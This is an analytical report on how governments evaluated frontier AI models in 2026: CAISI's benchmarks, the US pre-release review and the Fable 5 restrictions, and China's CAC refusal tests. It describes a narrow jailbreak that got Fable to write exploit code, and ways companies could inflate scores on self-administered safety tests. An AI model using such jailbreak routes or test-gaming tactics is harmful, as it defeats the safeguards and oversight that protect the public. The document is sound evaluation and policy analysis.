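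CAISI can keep prompts away from a developer by running the model on cloud computers that it controls. It did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek couldn't log the test items, but it also couldn't point out mistakes in the set-up. To compensate, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That check would catch a badly installed model but would be less likely to catch a problem in tasks that require the model to use tools.

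By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. Much of the difference comes from the two organisations' choice of benchmarks. CAISI fixed its list in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, and it included two held-out tests. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to measure how well a model can rewrite a program in another language. The other was a restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

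| Benchmark | Held out? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | No | 46% | 32% (estimate) | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Yes | 63% | 46% | |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 60% | 44% | 41% |

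DeepSeek's model scores within five points of Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three tests but falls 16 or 17 points behind on the held-out ones. The simplest explanation is that the harder tests separate models better, though contamination may have contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows a similar pattern, trailing Claude by six points or less on the first three tests and by 19 on PortBench. Both weaker models also trail by 14 points on the cyber test, which was not held out. To find out whether contamination contributed, CAISI would need new questions that match the public ones in subject and difficulty.

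CAISI combines the results using a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so Claude should have about a 75% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. The method gives each of five subjects equal weight, and a different choice of subjects could shorten or lengthen the eight-month gap.

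CAISI gave American models the same held-out tests as DeepSeek, and those tests may have leaked more easily to the American developers. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are closed models, which outsiders normally test through an API. Unless the companies agreed not to keep the prompts, or gave CAISI the weights, they had a better chance than DeepSeek of seeing PortBench. If CAISI reuses PortBench, the American models could score higher next time.

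Open weights don't help if the test happens before the developer releases them. The British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the planned release of its weights on 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they ran. They used a public test of 41 software flaws and The Last Ones, a simulated network the UK institute had already used on many models. Kimi K3 finished the network in 1 of 10 attempts. If Moonshot or a company working for it ran the servers, it may have been able to see the prompts. Using a public test and a much-used one would have limited the damage from such a leak.

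The American models in that comparison had their safeguards disabled, which required their developers' cooperation. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its lower score. The same approach could give American developers a misleading lead over a model that refused more often.

### Whether the Chinese reports are fair

The political presentation of the first DeepSeek report gives readers a reason to distrust it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American business, and NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving CAISI to another department, partly because Commerce's economic mission could conflict with safety.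 That conflict is greater when the department publishes a comparison of American companies with foreign competitors.

The later reports include some results that a purely promotional exercise would have left out. Although the 2025 report found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance, CAISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on 5 of 7 benchmarks. NIST (2026) reported that an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found signs that the model resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. These results don't remove the conflict of interest, but CAISI published enough about its settings and methods for other researchers to repeat the public tests.

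Khanna complained that CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had no scores for how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points. The administration's AI plan had told CAISI to examine this in Chinese models, and the early reports did so. Five months before the DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test for this in future and requested an answer by 1 September. Dropping a category without explanation makes a series of reports harder to trust, whichever developer benefits.

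### The pause in public reports

In June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out President Trump's new executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources for this account. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

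*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, later overstated the pause by reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST released the assessments of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July. Its list of the centre's publications also includes an August assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and new draft guidance on testing. All the model assessments on that list since June concern Chinese models, so the pause seems to have mainly affected American ones.

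It may not have changed much for them, because most of CAISI's work with American developers was already private. The same list shows only a handful of reports on particular models before June, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

An evaluator can keep test items from attackers and developers without keeping its whole report secret. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave scores, settings and error margins without revealing the PortBench items.

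At the end of June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, calling for CAISI to resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and people who build benchmarks, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security problems in DeepSeek's models. He accepted that national security might limit what CAISI could publish.

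Publication would also help the five developers trust the testing. Without it, Google DeepMind can't easily check whether OpenAI's model had more attempts or a larger computing budget. It has to rely on what CAISI says privately or what OpenAI chooses to include in its own report. Publishing each model's test conditions but not its scores would deal with much of this problem without turning the results into a contest.

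### Closer to the White House

CAISI has also lost much of its independence from political officials. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director then served as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Cairncross and Kratsios. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross,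 who had helped to stop the centre's public reports, was thus also gaining direct authority over some of its senior staff.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions or soften findings to suit the industry. The article gave no example of an altered result. Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which the government had labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. If Anthropic suspects that officials will use a poor result against it, it has a reason to share less with testers than its rivals do, even without proof of interference. Its rivals may wonder whether a company on good terms with the White House will get an easier test or a quicker answer.

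The change also has supporters, who think the centre could gain influence and money. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Transformer found that CAISI appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access to it, but that the results seemed to have little effect on the decision. Such decisions may depend more on evidence if the testers work closer to the people who make them. Every developer would then have more reason to care about its test, including whether a rival got better conditions.

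CAISI has little money to test five companies equally. The Associated Press put CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer estimated about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Transformer expected this to protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it recruit. The law could also require the centre to publish its standard terms, so that the five developers could check that they had signed the same agreement.

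## The unpublished US framework of 2026 and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Besides CAISI, other parts of the US government review new AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need a special review before release. The White House finished the rules for this review in August but did not publish them. In June, while officials were still writing the rules, the government imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

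### How the order works

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review in four steps:

1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
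3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, for example so that a bank or power company can fix its own systems before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days' access, according to a Politico report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not count as covered.

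Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using this review to create a compulsory licence for new models. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that developers keep control over when they release a model. It also told clients to expect careful negotiation over what they hand over, for how long and who sees it. Rival developers could therefore end up with different terms, as they could under CAISI's agreements.

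### What needs to be secret

The test items need to stay secret, like those in any held-out test of a dangerous skill. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Secrecy might stop a developer from weakening its model just enough to stay below the threshold, but it also makes it hard for the developer to tell whether to plan for a month of government review.

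A secret threshold can also leak through the NSA's decisions. Developers can ask about models that are still under development, and each answer reveals whether a model is over the threshold. A developer with 100 versions of a model ranked by ability could find the first version over the threshold with seven yes-or-no answers. A developer is unlikely to submit seven versions, but even two or three answers would narrow the range. To treat developers equally, the government would have to give each the same number of answers.

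A developer can't change its score by knowing the rules of the review, such as how much notice each company gets, who may read the results and how to challenge a decision. Competitors need to know these rules, and the consequences of a bad result, to check that they get equal treatment. Publishing the consequences might give developers a reason to want a low score, but the events of June had already given them one.

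### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. If the larger group had not seen the draft, the three developers had a chance to shape the rules before their competitors saw them.

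Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House answered that some parts of the evaluation legitimately need secrecy. The benchmark does, but that doesn't explain why the government can't publish the rest.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

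The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. It did not ask for test items. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite a September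 agreement with the group.

One of the withheld records is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions for it, which broadly cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The first exemption seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The framework may, however, contain a classified passage, such as the threshold. The government would normally have to release whatever it could separate from that passage, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate anything in the 60 pages.

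### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of those safeguards.

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, but it doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's direct competitors were among the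 callers.

Amazon had several interests in the matter. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It was also among the first companies to receive the earlier Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping companies find and fix flaws in their software. But Amazon also makes AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

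Rivalry alone probably doesn't explain the call, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

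According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a program's code and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of task, and said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

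Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems normally ask.

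These comparisons suggest that Amazon's results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't show whether the technique would have worked on harder tasks, where Fable's underlying model is much better than its competitors. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post included no results from those harder tasks.

Accounts also differ on how serious the vulnerabilities were. Anthropic described the ones it saw as minor and already known. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, cited public reports that the technique gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Publishing Amazon's report, without any dangerous details, could have settled the disagreement.

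### The order to Anthropic

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and warning of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

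Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often but stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques.

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers did not share the view that the original safeguards were inadequate.

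On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

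### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

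OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed to it because this was the best route to a wider release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the same objection in a memo to staff. The model became generally available on 9 July.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
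|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Licence requirement, backed by penalties | Request |
| Reason and evidence | A reported jailbreak; Anthropic says the government described it only verbally | High capability; no reported jailbreak |
| Chance to reply | 90 minutes' notice, by Anthropic's account; hours of talks, by an official's | Discussions before launch |
| Duration | 18 days; 14 for some Mythos 5 users | 13 days |
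| Terms of wider release | New safeguard, plus promises of closer cooperation | More testing and coordination during the preview |

OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A person familiar with Anthropic's case told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that they expected companies to avoid crossing the White House. The government may therefore be able to get what it wants just by asking, which leaves a developer with no formal decision to challenge.

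### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but they did not explain the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

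David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's fullest public account, which Nolan summarised. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, he said, the administration acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

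Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, Herrera and Nolan reported, citing the Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, a source close to Anthropic said. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

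An official also told Axios that the government had not restricted other companies' models because they did not exceed Mythos's level of ability. The official said any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

The government had a serious case for acting quickly, because Fable was already on sale and it could reasonably worry that attackers would find the same technique before Anthropic fixed it. But a rule against giving the model to foreigners was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, because an American attacker could have used the jailbreak too. The controls stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones.

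### The critics' case

Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw widely used models over narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop. It doubted that any developer could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but outside experts made similar points to Herrera and Nolan. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and clear process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

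Several lawyers doubted that the government had the power it used. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Commerce had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the software or its code, was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown found three official opinions to that effect still on the department's website, and noted that Congress was considering a bill to grant the power the department seemed to assume it already had. The firm saw some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground.

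Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to exporters, usually about particular customers. Secrecy does less damage in those cases than among competing AI developers, who need to know whether their own models could be restricted next. The article called on the department to explain the threat and what a developer must do to remove it.

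Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could make developers less open with the government. Safeguard testing depends on people looking for weaknesses and reporting them, but a company has a reason to avoid both if a report can take its product off the market within hours.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence the department had used, whether Anthropic had seen it and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

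### Did the government treat Anthropic unfairly?

Some of the difference in treatment has a reasonable explanation. Fable was already in public use when Amazon reported the flaw, but OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and could limit its release without taking anything away from customers. OpenAI had also been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline. The request to OpenAI also shows that the government did not restrict Anthropic alone.

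Differences in capability explain less about the restrictions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. On the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and parts of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. These results make the "Mythos-like" description plausible, but they don't show how GPT-5.6 ranks against Mythos 5 because they compare it with an older Mythos model.

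Anthropic's earlier cooperation counts against the official explanation. The company had told the government Fable's release date several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic says it had also worked with the US government and the UK institute on attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The US government issued no similar order in the spring, when the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's fix. The official's explanation to Axios would account for this difference only if GPT-5.5 was clearly less capable than Mythos, and the UK institute's published scores don't distinguish it from Mythos Preview.

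There is also bad feeling between Anthropic and the administration. Even before the company's dispute with the government over military uses of AI, Sacks had accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation. He denied that the export controls were related to that dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or simply being extreme about national security.

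The public evidence is not enough to establish the motive, but it shows that Anthropic got a worse procedure. The danger of a live product could justify short notice, but not withholding written evidence for days afterwards or leaving the company without published conditions for getting its models back. Commerce could answer much of the criticism by testing Amazon's technique on several companies' models with the same tasks, including some hard enough to reveal Mythos-level ability. If only Fable gave an attacker substantial new help, the government would have good grounds for treating it differently.

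### Choosing trusted partners

Early access gives trusted partners a chance to improve their security. It also gives them a commercial advantage, since they can start building products with a model before their competitors have it. Some partners also develop AI models themselves, including Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined Project Glasswing at the start. These partners can study a competitor's model before release and report its flaws to the government.

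It is unclear how much control the government has over the choice. Axios described OpenAI's first partners as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part. In Anthropic's case, officials formally approved a group of US organisations before those organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Without published criteria, a company left off a list can't tell whether it failed a security requirement, lacked a good reason for early access or had fallen out of favour.

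### Two proposals for independent assessment

In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that NIST address this by publishing criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A power company, for example, might qualify because it runs part of the electricity grid. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the test items, although applicants might describe themselves to fit the criteria.

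Liu also objects to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services that outside assessors have checked.

Liu answers the objection that another assessor would add cost and delay by pointing out that these centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. They don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. An assessor in that position could still catch technical errors, but it would do less to reassure a company that suspects political bias. Each extra organisation that handles the test items also increases the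 risk of a leak.

The federation's other proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), would rely on private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, pay them from voluntary developer fees, and assign them to audits. Developers now often choose their own outside testers, which gives testers a reason to avoid upsetting their clients. Under the proposal, a developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor because the clearinghouse would make the assignment.

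The fees are a weak point, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to pay. Congress could make them compulsory, but the industry would then oppose the scheme more. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, so it proposes that private firms do the testing. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure when it decided which firms to accredit and which developers they should audit.

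Using several auditors would also make it harder to compare developers. One auditor might allow a model more attempts or write harder tasks than another, so a gap in scores could come from differences between the auditors. The clearinghouse could require identical test conditions and hold a common set of test items, releasing them to an auditor only during a test.

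## China's safety tests for chatbots before public release

China requires chatbots to be tested before release. A company must register its chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before opening it to the public, and officials test the model before approving it. They mainly check its answers about politics, and check much less for dangerous skills such as hacking. China has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, but in June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

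Registration is closer to a safeguard test than a capability test, because officials check whether a model withholds certain answers. Chinese companies that failed have not always found out why.

### How a company registers

广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou, describes the procedure:

1. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office.
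2. It prepares its documents, including a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests its own model, writes a safety report and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it in line with the office's feedback and submits it again.
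6. The CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and the model a second time. It then issues a registration number or makes the company start again.

Officials get one account with the company's content filters and one without, so they can tell whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a separate filter blocks it.

The procedure may be less orderly in practice. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in 2024. Some sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC used outside agencies for testing, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies. The process also changed so often that two companies applying a few months apart could have different experiences.

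### The published requirements

Two documents set the rules for companies' own tests. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003 in February 2024. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is national standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect on 1 November 2025. Under both, each company must write three banks of questions and test its model on random samples from them.

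| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These figures are the same in both documents, so the 2024 numbers still apply. Press reports sometimes merge the tests. For example, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) claimed that a model must refuse 95% of 2,000 questions, but the 95% threshold applies only to the separate refusal bank.

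The general bank must cover 31 published risks. Eight concern politics, security and harmful content, such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and giving unreliable medical information. A company needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It must update the bank at least once a month.

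The 2025 standard adds that the questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it produces, such as images and audio. For the general test, TC260-003 required three samples, one checked by people, one by keyword search and one by a classifier. The new standard requires only two, one checked by people and one by software.

TC260-003 included a warning for companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it included no test for these dangers. Bit Wise noted in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft national standard dropped even this warning.

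The national standard is recommended, so it does not legally bind companies. Its main text sets the 90% mark, but the sizes of the banks and both refusal marks appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference". Bit Wise expected companies to treat the standard as binding anyway, because it describes the documents they have to submit.

### Refusing too little and too much

A chatbot that refused every question would do well on the first two tests. The third keeps companies from passing by refusing everything, by including ordinary questions about 13 sensitive subjects, among them China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs. A model might have to refuse to write an essay calling for a region to secede but answer a question about the customs of people who live there.

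The safest way for a chatbot to pass both refusal tests is often to give the government's official position. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. The chatbots repeated the government's authorised wording when asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leadership.

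The 5% limit on refusals applies to the test as a whole, so it doesn't prevent a model from refusing every question on one subject. Only 20 of the 500 questions have to be about China's political system. A model that refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 4% and would probably pass. A separate limit for each subject would prevent this, but the test would need more questions per subject to give a reliable result.

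All three tests also use plain questions, with no attempt to trick the model, so a chatbot can pass and still be easy to jailbreak. CAISI successfully jailbroke DeepSeek's models, which is consistent with this weakness.

### Companies mark their own tests

Companies can hire an outside agency to run the published tests, but Bit Wise found that almost all did the testing themselves, which gives them several ways to raise their scores.

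One way for a company to improve its chance of passing is to draw more than one sample. Suppose a model wrongly answers 30 of the 500 questions it should refuse, a refusal rate of 94%. It should fail, but it would pass on a random sample of 300 questions about one time in six. If the company drew five samples, the model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. The sampling rules set no limit on the number of draws.

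A company can also train its model on its own test questions. The 2025 standard suggests improving a model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again, but doesn't require a new bank for the second test. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the final score should come from questions that weren't used in training.

Officials receive the company's test questions with its application, which gives them some protection against a test that is too easy. TC260-003 also requires three signatures on a company's own report, including one from its legal representative, so managers can't easily blame a junior employee for a false result.

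Inspectors have still found problems after companies' self-assessments. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry reported on its inspections of registered models. According to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the bureau found that more than 60% of companies had problems with their training data. The standard requires companies to check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The bureau's finding suggests that registration is weak evidence of good data practices, but it does not prove that companies falsified those checks, because the inspectors may also have looked for other kinds of problem.

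### The officials' own questions

The CAC does not publish the questions its officials ask, how many they ask or how they score the answers, so a company can meet every published pass mark and still fail.

Officials also seem to expect more than the published minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells help with these rules, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97%, Bit Wise reported. It said provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the standard. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal gave much larger numbers of 20,000 to 70,000 general questions and 5,000 to 10,000 for the model to refuse, which Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) repeated. The gap may reflect differences between provinces or over time, either of which would mean that rivals faced different requirements.

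A 97% target makes sense even if officials use the published 95% pass mark. On 300 new questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would pass about 57% of the time, while one with a rate of 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

The questions may not stay secret after a company's first test. Officials use accounts that the company sets up, normally on its own servers, so the company may be able to read their questions in its logs. The Guangzhou guide contains no instruction to turn logging off. A company that fails may therefore know what officials asked, but not which answers they disliked. If officials reuse the questions, the company can change every answer that looks risky before its second attempt.

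### Failing without a clear reason

The best first-hand account comes from a Financial Times article of July 2024, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team tested the company's model in a conference room at its office. The company failed for a reason that the employee said "wasn't very clear", so it talked to its peers and did "a bit of guessing and adjusting". It passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

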